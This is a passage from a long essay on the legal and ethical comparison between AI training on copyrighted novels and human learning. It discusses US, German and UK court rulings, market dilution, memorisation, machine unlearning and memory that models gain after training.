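People can object to the scale of AI training without wanting to prohibit it. The streaming rules are an example of the law responding in steps. Anyone may play a song at home for free, a service that chooses the songs can use the statutory licence, and a service that gives listeners full control must reach an agreement with the owner. The levies on copying equipment are a similar compromise. A developer's obligations could likewise grow with the amount of material it uses, perhaps starting with disclosure and rising to payment.

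The exact threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, like the voting age, but that is not a reason to avoid setting one. A flat ban is harder to defend on grounds of scale. A hobbyist who trains a small model on ten books from her own shelf uses less text than most readers do, so forbidding her would require a difference between people and machines that doesn't depend on scale.

A threshold based on quantity alone would also burden the wrong people. A linguist who counts "shall" across a century of fiction may process more novels than she could read in several lifetimes, and search engines process more still. Solove and Hartzog reject a blanket ban on scraping personal data for the same reason, since journalists, researchers and search engines depend on scraping. They want the law to require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage it where it serves the public interest and restrict it where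 the use is harmful or risky. A similar rule for training would use scale to decide which projects need scrutiny, then judge those projects by their purpose and effects.

The company with the 200 novels would probably fall below any such threshold. Its 20 million words are about 6 per cent of what an ordinary reader reads in a lifetime, and it trained its general model on licensed and out-of-copyright text. The novelists therefore can't complain that the company read too much, and they have more reason to worry about the thousand novels its customers can order in one evening.

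## Whether competition from the learner's output matters

The student may also take readers from the novelists she learned from. Suppose her first book is a thriller, and 300 people buy it instead of a thriller by one of those 200 novelists. That novelist loses money because the student learned from her, yet hardly anyone would say the student owes her for the lost sales. John Stuart Mill gave the general reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession gains from other people's disappointment, and that society should intervene only against force, fraud or treachery.

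The company's novels also take readers, and they can do so without copying a line from anyone. If the novelists have a complaint against the company but not against the student, the company's competition must differ from the student's in some way that matters. Many critics point to market dilution, the harm authors suffer from a flood of competing works that do not copy theirs. In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether this harm counts.

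### Teaching schoolchildren to write

The authors who sued Anthropic said that people could use Claude to produce works that compete with theirs. Judge Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to "an explosion of competing works". He held that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

The authors who sued Anthropic had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text, and Anthropic filtered Claude's output to prevent this. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge Alsup compared the training to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books, and called it "quintessentially transformative". Anthropic had also bought printed books in bulk, mostly second-hand, taken them apart and scanned them. Alsup thought this was fair use too, because it saved space, made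 the books searchable and put no new copies into circulation. He refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, even though the company trained models on some of them and later paid for copies of some.

By this reasoning, the company with the 200 novels did nothing unlawful, since it bought its copies and scanned them for its own use. Judge Alsup made the same distinction for people in a passage of the ruling that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduced in *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). He wrote that readers may have to pay to get a text, but not again each time they read or remember it.

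The Authors Guild, in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, complained that Judge Alsup had ignored the harm from a saturated market. The Copyright Alliance, in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, called his comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write absurd, citing the speed and scale of generative AI and its ability to memorise.

Scale alone doesn't defeat Alsup's comparison. Schools have taught billions of people to write, some of those people have written books, and nobody thinks schools should have compensated the authors they taught from for the extra competition. But schools also teach children to read, and many of those children grow up to buy books, so mass education enlarged the market for novels as well as the number of novelists. A model that writes novels adds competition without enlarging that market, because it doesn't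 buy books.

### Chhabria's reply

Judge Chhabria responded to Alsup two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He called the comparison "inapt" because no child can produce books as fast as a person using a model. He said it did not justify dismissing the effect on the market, which he considers the most important factor in a fair use decision.

Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria considered three ways in which this might have damaged their sales or income. The first was that Llama might reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to output more than 50 words from any of them. The second was that the authors might have lost fees for licensing their books as training data. Like Alsup, Chhabria refused to count those fees, because an owner loses a possible fee every time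 a court lets somebody copy for free. If the lost fee counted as harm, owners would win every case. The moral argument can be circular in the same way, since a novelist can't prove that the company owes her a fee by pointing out that it never paid one.

Chhabria thought the authors might have won on market dilution. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) recalls that he had asked about it repeatedly at the hearing. But the authors did not mention dilution in their complaint, and later they offered only a brief expert discussion of articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon. Chhabria listed what was missing:

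- Nobody had shown that Llama itself, and not some other model, could write such books.
- Nobody had examined whether those books competed with these authors' books, which included a comedian's memoir and a non-fiction work on domestic violence.
- Nobody had measured any lost sales, while Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3.
- Nobody had compared Llama with a model that hadn't trained on copyrighted books.

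He therefore ruled for Meta, adding that the result might be "in significant tension with reality". The ruling binds only the thirteen authors. His view that training without permission will usually be illegal did not decide the case, and other judges need not follow it.

The two judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup judged Anthropic's permanent library as a separate use. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, and since he found the training transformative, he excused the downloads too. He would have counted them against Meta if they had helped the pirate sites, for example by bringing in advertising money, but the authors had no evidence of this.

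### A direct competitor

The appeals court that ruled against Ross Intelligence in September 2026 considered a simpler kind of competition. Ross's search engine took a legal question in plain language and returned passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns, without writing anything itself. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Ross hired the firm LegalEase to make the training data. LegalEase's writers produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

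The writers took many of the questions from headnotes on Westlaw, because this was easier than inventing them. The passage graded "great" was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions, and the trial judge found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Ross advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched to Ross.

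Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote. Brinsa quotes the appeals court's answer that Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best", since Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help researchers find law. The court said that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying", and Ross did not need to copy because it could have written its questions from the free opinions.

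| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works copied | Books | Books | 2,243 headnotes |
| System | Claude, which writes text | Llama, which writes text | A search engine, which writes nothing |
| Training | Fair use | Fair use, on the evidence offered | Not fair use |
| Pirated copies | Keeping them in a library was not fair | Downloading them for training was fair | Not at issue |
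| Competition | Like that of children who learn to write | Could decide such cases, but these authors had no evidence | A direct substitute for Westlaw |

The Ross case is a poor test of the argument from human learning because people did the copying. If LegalEase's writers had studied headnotes to learn how to frame legal questions and then written their own questions, they probably would not have infringed copyright. Instead, they reproduced the headnotes' wording, and Ross trained its system on what they wrote.

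Montgomery-Reeves called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and her ruling leaves open the main questions about generative models. Ross's product had the same use as Westlaw, whereas a chatbot has many uses that its training texts don't have. Ross also threatened a single rival with a single product, so the court could find harm without deciding whether a large number of small competitors counts. Ross had an obvious alternative, while a developer of a general model can argue that it needs a great variety of text, as Alsup accepted.

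Some of the reasoning could still hurt the company with the 200 novels. It uses them to sell novels, which is also why the novelists wrote them, and Ross lost even though it never showed anyone a headnote. Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. Brinsa says it is a mistake to read the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT. The Copyright Alliance's Madigan (2026) thinks generative AI defendants should be worried, and the lawyers Law360 cites expect courts to test the reasoning in pending cases almost immediately.

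Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Dave Hansen, criticises the court for getting the merger doctrine wrong and doing "a disservice to fair use". Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, since protecting the wording would give its author control of the idea. Westlaw's editors keep headnotes to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the judge's language, which leaves limited room to vary the wording. If the wording had merged with the legal point, Ross would not have needed a fair use defence. The court answered that the headnotes showed a creative spark. The dispute hardly matters for novels, because there are countless ways to tell a story.

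The next important ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the claims of the *Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have argued over summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a decision on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The US government supports OpenAI, and government lawyers told Stein that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Several of the briefs attack the theory of market dilution. The Copyright Alliance argues in a brief for the publishers that a market in training licences already exists, so losing it is real harm, and cites deals such as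 the one between the *Times* and Amazon.

### Which losses the training causes

Chhabria's last criticism of the authors' evidence was that nobody had compared Llama with a model trained without copyrighted books. That criticism also matters outside the case. An AI company could sell novels without training on any particular author's books, so not every sale that authors lose to AI results from training on their work.

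Suppose one of the 200 novelists would sell 5,000 copies a year if there were no AI novels. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the losses divide.

| What the company trains on | Copies she sells |
|---|---|
| The company sells no AI novels | 5,000 |
| Licensed text and old books only | 4,600 |
| The same, plus the other 199 novels | 4,003 |
| The same, plus all 200 novels | 4,000 |

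She loses 1,000 sales to AI. She would have lost 400 of them even to a model that never trained on any of the 200 novels. The other 600 are lost because the model trained on the 200 as a group, but training on her own book accounts for only three of those.

A company could use the last figure to argue that it has barely harmed her. US courts block this argument by asking what would happen if everybody did what the defendant did. The same question works in ethics because many small acts can add up to a harm that none does alone, as with surveillance. On this view, the relevant loss is the 600. Nobody can know whether that loss is large or small in practice without comparing models.

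Chhabria expected the losses to vary greatly between authors. People who want a book by Agatha Christie will not accept a substitute, but large numbers of AI mysteries might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought romances, spy novels and gardening books were more at risk than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He also expected readers to care more about human authorship in novels than in news reports.

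### The case against counting dilution

Meta, a group of law professors and the legal scholar Matthew Sag argued that competition should count against a developer only if the competing works themselves infringe copyright. Otherwise copyright would protect authors from works that copy nothing it covers, even though it has never let a spy novelist stop others from writing spy novels.

Chhabria replied that a reader who buys an AI romance instead of one written by a person has still replaced one book with another. Meta cited cases in which courts let games companies copy code to make competing products. Chhabria said those cases were different because the companies did not benefit from the creative expression in the code, whereas training on well-written books makes a model write better.

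If benefiting from other people's expression made competition unfair, the student's thriller would be unfair too, because she also writes better for having read good novels. Chhabria's argument therefore depends on quantity. He admits that a single similar book does too little harm to matter, and that the danger comes from a technology that can generate millions.

But people, too, can fill a market with works that resemble one author's. Thousands of crime writers have learned from Christie, and together they must have taken some of her sales. Nobody thinks they wronged her, individually or as a group. Anyone who thinks AI novels are different must explain why it is worse for machines to fill the market with mysteries than for people to do so.

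Chhabria answers that copyright exists to preserve the incentive for people to create. When Christie's readers turned to other crime writers, the money went to people whom copyright also encourages to write, but when readers switch to a model's mysteries, the money goes to whoever runs the model, and fewer people may find it worthwhile to write mysteries. Yet Chhabria also quotes the Supreme Court's statement that copyright aims at the "broad public availability" of literature and the arts. If readers only want plenty of good mysteries, a cheap supply from machines serves them well, and having fewer human mystery writers would be no more regrettable than having fewer hand weavers. The loss is more serious if people also value novels because another person had something to tell them.

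A middle position is to protect authors because future models may still need new human writing to train on. If the market drives authors out, machine-written books could eventually get worse too. Even someone who cares only about the supply of good books could accept this reason, though it depends on a prediction about technology.

As with image generators trained on licensed pictures, permission wouldn't prevent the lost income. If the company paid all 200 novelists for licences, a novelist outside that group would still lose the same number of sales and receive nothing. Mass Law Blog suggests that legislation, such as collective licensing, may deal with dangers this broad better than lawsuits over fair use. A tax on AI novels, or a rule that booksellers must label them, would address the flood of such books whichever ones the developer had used for training.

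### What readers prefer

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested whether training on an author's books makes a model a better rival. They had three leading AI models and writers trained in top creative-writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors. 159 readers, a mix of creative-writing students and members of the public, compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them.

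In one part of the experiment, the models worked from instructions and examples. In another, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. The table gives the expert readers' preferences as odds ratios, where a value below 1 means they preferred the human writers and a value above 1 means they preferred the AI.

| What the experts judged | AI with instructions only | AI trained further on the author's works |
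|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of the writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

The experts strongly preferred the human writers until the model had trained on the author's books, and then they preferred the model. Ordinary readers had mixed views of the models that worked from instructions, and also moved towards the AI after the extra training. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97 per cent of the passages written before the extra training and 3 per cent of those written after it. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers put at 99.7 per cent less than a professional writer would charge. The $81 does not cover the work of turning passages into a finished book.

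This comes closer than anything in the *Kadrey* record to the comparison Chhabria wanted, because the gain came from training on the authors' own works. But ChatGPT may already have been trained on some of those books, so the experiment measures the effect of concentrated further training, not the difference between a model trained on copyrighted novels and one that wasn't. The human competitors were also imitating someone else's style, and a model that imitates a Nobel laureate better than a student does may still not write as well as the laureate. A 450-word passage also doesn't test whether a model can write a coherent novel, although models have improved a good deal since 2025.

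The company with the 200 novels has only one book by each novelist, so it would probably imitate none of them as closely. A novelist would have more to fear if the company bought everything she had written.

Readers in a shop would often know that a machine had written a book, and Chhabria guessed that this would matter to them for novels. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College tested the guess by having more than 650 Americans read the opening of the same AI-written story, after telling half of them that a human had written it. People who knew that an AI had written it rated it as more predictable and less authentic, but they gave up as much of their payment and spent as much time to read the ending as the others did. A dislike of AI fiction may therefore protect novelists less than readers' stated opinions suggest, at least for a short story that people have already started.

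### What has happened in markets

The clearest evidence that generative AI takes paid work from people comes from freelance work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers on the platform Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Freelancers in exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month than those in less exposed ones, and their monthly earnings fell about 5 per cent. A good record did not protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost more than others.

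Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu examined nearly 1.4 million job advertisements from a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for work the chatbot could easily do had fallen by 21 per cent relative to those for jobs that depend on manual skills. Advertisements for writing jobs fell by about 30 per cent. After the release of image generators, advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent.

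These studies found falls in commissions. A client who once paid someone to write a product description can now get one from a chatbot, and she might do so even if its developer had never trained it on a novel. The studies show that AI competes with people for this work, but they can't show how much of that competition depends on training without permission.

Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied a case closer to dilution, in which an online image marketplace began to admit AI-generated pictures. The supply of images grew sharply and buyers gained from the wider choice, while the number of artists selling pictures made without AI fell. Both sides of the argument about copyright's purpose can cite this result.

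The book market has changed quickly too. In 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that new releases on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. More books do not necessarily mean fewer sales for existing authors, since many AI books may hardly sell. But large numbers of unread books can still make good ones harder to find, which burdens unknown writers more than famous ones.

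The student is one of those unknown writers, and she will have to sell her finished novel alongside the company's. Developers defend their training by appealing to her freedom to learn. If dilution proves as serious as Chhabria fears, she will still be free to learn from the 200 novelists but less likely to earn a living as a writer.

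## What changes when the learner is a product that can be copied and sold

The student can sell her novels, but she can't sell the ability to write them, because it stays in her head. The company's model is a file of numbers, so the company can run a thousand copies of it, rent it out, sell it to a rival, publish it or delete it. This raises questions that don't arise for the student, including whether the file is itself a copy of the 200 novels, who profits from what the model can do, and whether anyone can undo the training.

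### Training as compression

Critics call a model a compressed copy of its training data, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) explains the comparison. Training aims to make the tokens of the training texts as probable as possible, as the toy model did when it raised the probability of "people" after "There are few". A network that did this perfectly could finish every training text from its opening words. On this view, training is the compression program, the weights are the compressed file, and running the model decompresses it. The user's prompt is the key that determines which text comes out.

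Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, each of which takes 17 bits to store.

15 trillion tokens × 17 bits = 255 trillion bits of training data

70 billion weights × 16 bits = 1.12 trillion bits of weights

255 ÷ 1.12 = about 230

The paper gives both totals a million times too large, which doesn't affect the ratio. Zip programs shrink English text to roughly a third of its size without losing any of it, and even the best compressors only reach around a ninth. A file 230 times smaller than its source must have lost most of the source's content.

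Franceschelli and colleagues accept this, and argue that some works survive much better than others. They tested Llama 3 70B on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in 1957 to show that a grammatical sentence can be nonsense. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It gave each remaining word a probability above 0.9. "Sleep" is not a likely word after "ideas" in ordinary English, so the model must have memorised the sentence.

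They conclude that the weights are either a copy of the training works or, more likely, a derivative work, meaning an adaptation that needs the original author's permission. Anyone who generated output from the weights would then need permission too.

That conclusion holds only for works that someone can get back out of the weights in recognisable form. The linguist's table of how often novelists wrote "shall" is also a much smaller file computed from their novels, but nobody would call it a copy or an adaptation, because no novel can be recovered from it. If compression alone were enough, three numbers in the toy model would be an adaptation of *Pride and Prejudice*. A photograph saved in a format that discards detail is still a copy, because people can open the file and recognise the picture.

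### Nine songs in Munich

A German court applied much the same test on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for them by song title, with no web search, and got altered but clearly recognisable versions.

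OpenAI answered that users can provoke a model into producing almost anything. To show this, it wrote a riddle of 13 tasks, such as multiplying 6 by 6 and naming a German goalkeeper, whose answers produced four lines from two of the songs. The judges in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) took the riddle as support for GEMA, because it was nothing like GEMA's prompts, which asked for a song by its title. GEMA's evidence also avoids the objection that Haviv and colleagues made to extraction experiments, since a title supplies hardly any of the lyrics.

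Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, if necessary with the help of a device. OpenAI argued that its weights only reflect patterns learned from the whole training set, and that nobody could point to the part that held a particular song. The court compared the weights to an MP3, which discards some of the sound and is still a copy, and to a progressive JPEG, which scatters the information about a picture through the file. The judges did not need to know in detail how memorisation works, because the model's output contained recognisable lyrics.

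European law also lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble training data, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping lyrics goes beyond analysing them.

Förster (2026) reports that German scholars are divided over the ruling. Hofmann finds it essentially convincing, while Peukert objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, thinks the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. Peukert's objection describes well how most works affect a model, but it is less convincing for these nine songs, because something in the weights has to explain why a title was enough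 to produce the lyrics.

OpenAI's appeal is pending. On 31 July 2026 the same chamber of the court ordered the music generator company Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026). That judgment is not final either, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

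### Stable Diffusion in London

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London had apparently reached the opposite result. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint about the training, which had not taken place in the UK, and relied instead on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". It argued that the model was an infringing copy because Stability had copied photographs to make it, whether or not the model still contained any of them.

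Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an intangible electronic file can be an infringing copy. But she held that the file must at some point have contained the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never did. In the judgment, published by The National Archives, she calls the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

One expert compared a training collection of 220 terabytes with a weights file of 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of about 64,000 to 1. The weights are therefore too small to hold all the pictures, but they could still hold some, and the experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical versions of training images. However, Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its photographs, and the judge had no evidence that the model had memorised one.

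A court could therefore accept both rulings without contradiction. Smith decided that a model is not a copy of a work merely because a developer copied the work to make the model. The Munich judges decided that a model is a copy of a song that it can reproduce. The U.S. Copyright Office takes roughly this combined position in its 2025 report, where whether a model's weights are a copy of a work depends on whether they retain substantial protected expression from it. On that approach, Llama 3.1 70B is probably a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

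Smith's ruling may be overturned on appeal. She gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the point before and reasonable lawyers could differ on it (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 16 December 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

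### Who keeps the skill

Even if the company's weights contain no passage from any of the 200 novels, they contain an ability, and the company owns it.

Suppose a publisher hires the student to write thrillers. In the UK, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs, but it does not own their ability to write. In the classic English case, *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), the House of Lords refused to let a maker of lifting machinery stop a former engineer from working for its competitors for seven years. Lord Shaw said that trade secrets belong to the employer, but that a man's aptitudes and skill "are his own property; they are himself".

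The student can ask for a raise, join a rival publisher, teach her friends or give up writing, but the company's model can't. Whatever the model learned from the 200 novels adds to the company's assets, which the company can use as collateral for a loan.

The company can also duplicate the model. A publisher that wants a thousand novelists with the student's reading needs a thousand people who have read the same 200 books. If each of them bought every book at £10, the books' publishers would take in £2 million. Libraries and second-hand shops would make the total much lower, but it would still grow with the number of readers. The company can buy the books once, for £2,000, and run a thousand copies of its model. A book is priced for one reader at a time, which is a stronger reason than the size of the training set to doubt that the company has paid enough.

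A writing tutor can pass on what she learned from the 200 novels to a thousand students who never buy them, and she owes the novelists nothing, so the number of people who benefit can't be the problem. But her students can use the skill for the rest of their lives and teach it to others, while a customer who rents the company's model gets a novel and has to pay again for the next one.

Private ownership isn't wrong in itself. An engineer may read everything her competitors have published and design a better pump, and her employer may patent it. Firms have long owned machines they built with ideas they got for free.

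A developer that claims the freedom to learn from others' work has a problem if it denies others the same freedom. OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. OpenAI could say that this rule rests on a contract customers are free to refuse, not on a right to stop people learning. But then it should respect similar contracts written by authors and publishers. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that licences and website terms can bind developers even where copyright would excuse the copying.

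### Forgetting on order

Judge Owen held George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord", but he could not order Harrison to forget "He's So Fine", the song it copied. A court can forbid an engineer to reveal a trade secret, but nobody can erase it from her memory, and few people would want judges to have that power even if the technology existed. Part of the case for not restricting human learning is that any thorough remedy would have to interfere with a person's mind.

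Deleting a model interferes with nobody's mind, on the ordinary view of models, and regulators already order such deletions. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. But deletion can be out of proportion to the harm. If a court ordered a model destroyed because it could recite nine songs, millions of people would lose a tool they use for other things.

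The order also has to reach every copy of the file. Stability ran a website, DreamStudio, where users typed a request and got a picture back. The weights stayed on servers outside the UK, and Stability could change them or switch them off. But it also published the weights of several versions, and Smith accepted that people in the UK might have downloaded them millions of times. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the models in question, but it could not make people delete their copies.

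Courts have limited control over even a hosted model. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the Munich order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could keep the same weights in another country, although it also has to stop giving users the song lyrics at issue.

Publishing a model's weights helps ideas circulate, but the developer can't correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. If the weights contain *Harry Potter*, each person who downloads them makes another copy of the book, probably without knowing it. So a developer that intends to publish its weights has a stronger duty to test for memorised text beforehand than one that keeps its model on its own servers.

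### Removing one book

A developer could avoid destroying a whole model by removing only the work that somebody complained about. Computer scientists call this machine unlearning. The toy model shows why it is difficult.

The toy model learned from Austen's sentence and then from Snicket's. Suppose Austen's heirs object. The developer recorded how far her sentence moved each weight, so it subtracts those movements from the final weights. The last row of the table shows the weights the model would have had if it had never learned from Austen.

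| Weights | "people" | "sights" | "reasons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both sentences | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| After subtracting Austen's adjustment | −0.23 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| After training on Snicket alone | −0.17 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

Subtracting Austen's adjustment overshoots because it leaves her effect on Snicket's. The size of his adjustment depended on the probabilities at the time, which her sentence had already changed. In a real model, each example's adjustment also depends on all the earlier examples, and developers don't normally record each one's effect.

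The sure way to remove a book's influence from a model is to train it again without the book, which costs as much as the first training. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper version in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. When an author objects, the developer retrains only the model that learned from her book. But each model learns from less data, which usually makes it worse, so the method suits small systems better than large language models.

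Other methods adjust the finished weights. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft further trained a version of Llama 2 on passages from the Harry Potter novels in which they had replaced distinctive terms with generic ones. This took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 184,000 processor-hours for the original training. Afterward, the model seemed unable to recall the books, and its scores on general tests hardly changed.

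Stricter tests gave worse results. Weijia Shi and colleagues (2024) compared eight unlearning methods on the Harry Potter books and on news articles. Most of the methods reduced word-for-word recall, but they often damaged the model's general abilities and handled large or repeated removal requests badly. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that shrinking a model by storing its weights less precisely, a common practice, can bring the forgotten material back. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, about 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge remained after unlearning, and about 83 per cent after shrinking. These experiments used small models by current standards, and the methods may have improved since. Still, the experiments show that a model can stop producing a text in ordinary tests while its weights hold most of what it needs to produce it.

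Developers also have to decide what counts as a book's influence. Removing *Harry Potter* from the training data still leaves quotations, reviews and fan fiction. Removing an obscure novel may make no noticeable difference to the model, as Dai and Gifford found for many individual pictures in the training data of image models.

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning would not help a developer that had broken the law, because copying without permission is an infringement as soon as it happens. They compare the developer to a thief who returns what he stole, who may get a lighter punishment but is still a thief. They are right about the past copying. They also argue that the work stays recoverable from the weights, which is a good objection to filters because filters leave the weights unchanged. But it doesn't apply to the perfect unlearning they assume for the sake of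 argument, where the model behaves exactly as if it had never trained on the work. A company that achieved this would still owe the novelist for the earlier use, if it owed her anything, but it would no longer be using her book.

### Books and recordings are products too

Defenders of training have a strong reply. The student's thriller is also a product of her learning, and her publisher can own the rights, copy it by the million and sell it. Printed copies, like open weights, can't be recalled. Musicians also learn from other people's songs and then sell recordings. If nobody objects to those products, it is hard to see why being a product should make a model different.

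Being a product that can be copied and sold is not enough to make a model's learning wrong, because people sell skills in copyable form too. A novel is only one result of the student's skill, and nobody can get her next thriller out of her last one, while a model's weights are arguably the skill itself. But the student could also write a handbook on how to hold back a secret, and she would owe nothing to the novelists who taught her. A programmer who has studied the great chess players' books can write a program that beats everyone she knows. Her employer can own the program and sell a million copies, and the players have no claim.

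The comparison has a disadvantage for developers, however, because people have much less freedom with books than with their own memories. JB was free to know *Paradise Lost* by heart. If the poem had still been in copyright, he would have been just as free to know it, but he would have infringed the copyright by typing it out from memory and selling the file. A company that sells a model with a novel in its weights is in the same position as JB would be if he sold that file.

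If a model is like a handbook, the rules for handbooks should apply to it. The student may put any technique she has learned into her handbook, but not long passages from the novels. She would be liable even if she copied them without realising it, as Harrison was. Developers who compare models to books therefore can't also argue that a model merely remembers.

Unlike a rented model, the handbook also lets buyers who have read it hold back a secret themselves, without paying the student again. The closest the company could offer is a model with published weights that contains nobody's chapters.

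## Whether a learner must be able to remember, feel and answer for what it does

A student who writes a handbook remembers some of the novels she drew on, though nobody expects the handbook itself to. She can tell an interviewer that she read one on a train at nineteen, imitated its opening for years and now finds it sentimental, and she can thank its author in her acknowledgements. Critics say a model can do none of this because it lacks a persistent state, meaning memory and character that carry over from one episode to the next and can change with experience.

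Most models do not change while people use them. A developer adjusts the weights during training, then stops, tests the result and releases it. When a thousand customers ask a model for a novel on the same evening, a thousand separate runs use the same weights and none of them alters them. What a customer types affects the output only while it stays in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time.

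A model's weights hold no record of its training as an event. If a customer asks a chatbot when it first read *Beloved*, it will answer, but the answer comes from patterns in what people write about reading.

### Memory added after training

Many chatbots can now save notes about a user and bring them into later conversations. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research methods that go further and let a system keep learning after its release. Some change the weights while the model is in use, and others store facts, reusable code or rules of conduct outside the weights. One method lets stored memories fade along a curve taken from the psychology of human forgetting, unless later conversations reinforce them. Writing notes takes less computation than changing weights, and people can inspect notes more easily, but the system recalls them less reliably.

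The Memory Company (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested the method that relies on notes. It wanted to address the problem that an agent with fixed weights can solve a difficult request today and start from scratch when the same request comes tomorrow. The company, whose name suggests a stake in the result, added a store that turns each episode into short rules in ordinary language. Agents with and without the store started with similar success rates. The rate then rose for agents with the store, on both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, and stayed flat for those without it.

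Updating the weights of a released model is harder. New training can damage what the model could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that changing the weights also invalidates test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals, because they all refer to one exact version. The paper proposes a way for a model to update its weights in use without changing the released file.

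So an agent in 2026 can use what it noted on Monday to do better on Friday. But its notes cover only what happened after release. A customer-service agent with a year of notes still has no record of the novels in its training data. Its operator can also edit the notes, wipe them or copy them into a thousand other agents. The Memory Company even had each of its two models read the notes that the other had built up, which the student can't do with a classmate's memories.

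A company could also get closer to how a student learns by having an agent read the 200 novels one at a time, take notes, and consult them when it writes. If the agent noted that the thirty-seventh novel hides a letter until chapter nine, it could later name that novel as the source of the idea. That would be a good answer to a complaint about credit, but it wouldn't help a company that trained on the novels, because training leaves no such record.

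### Whether the learner must remember

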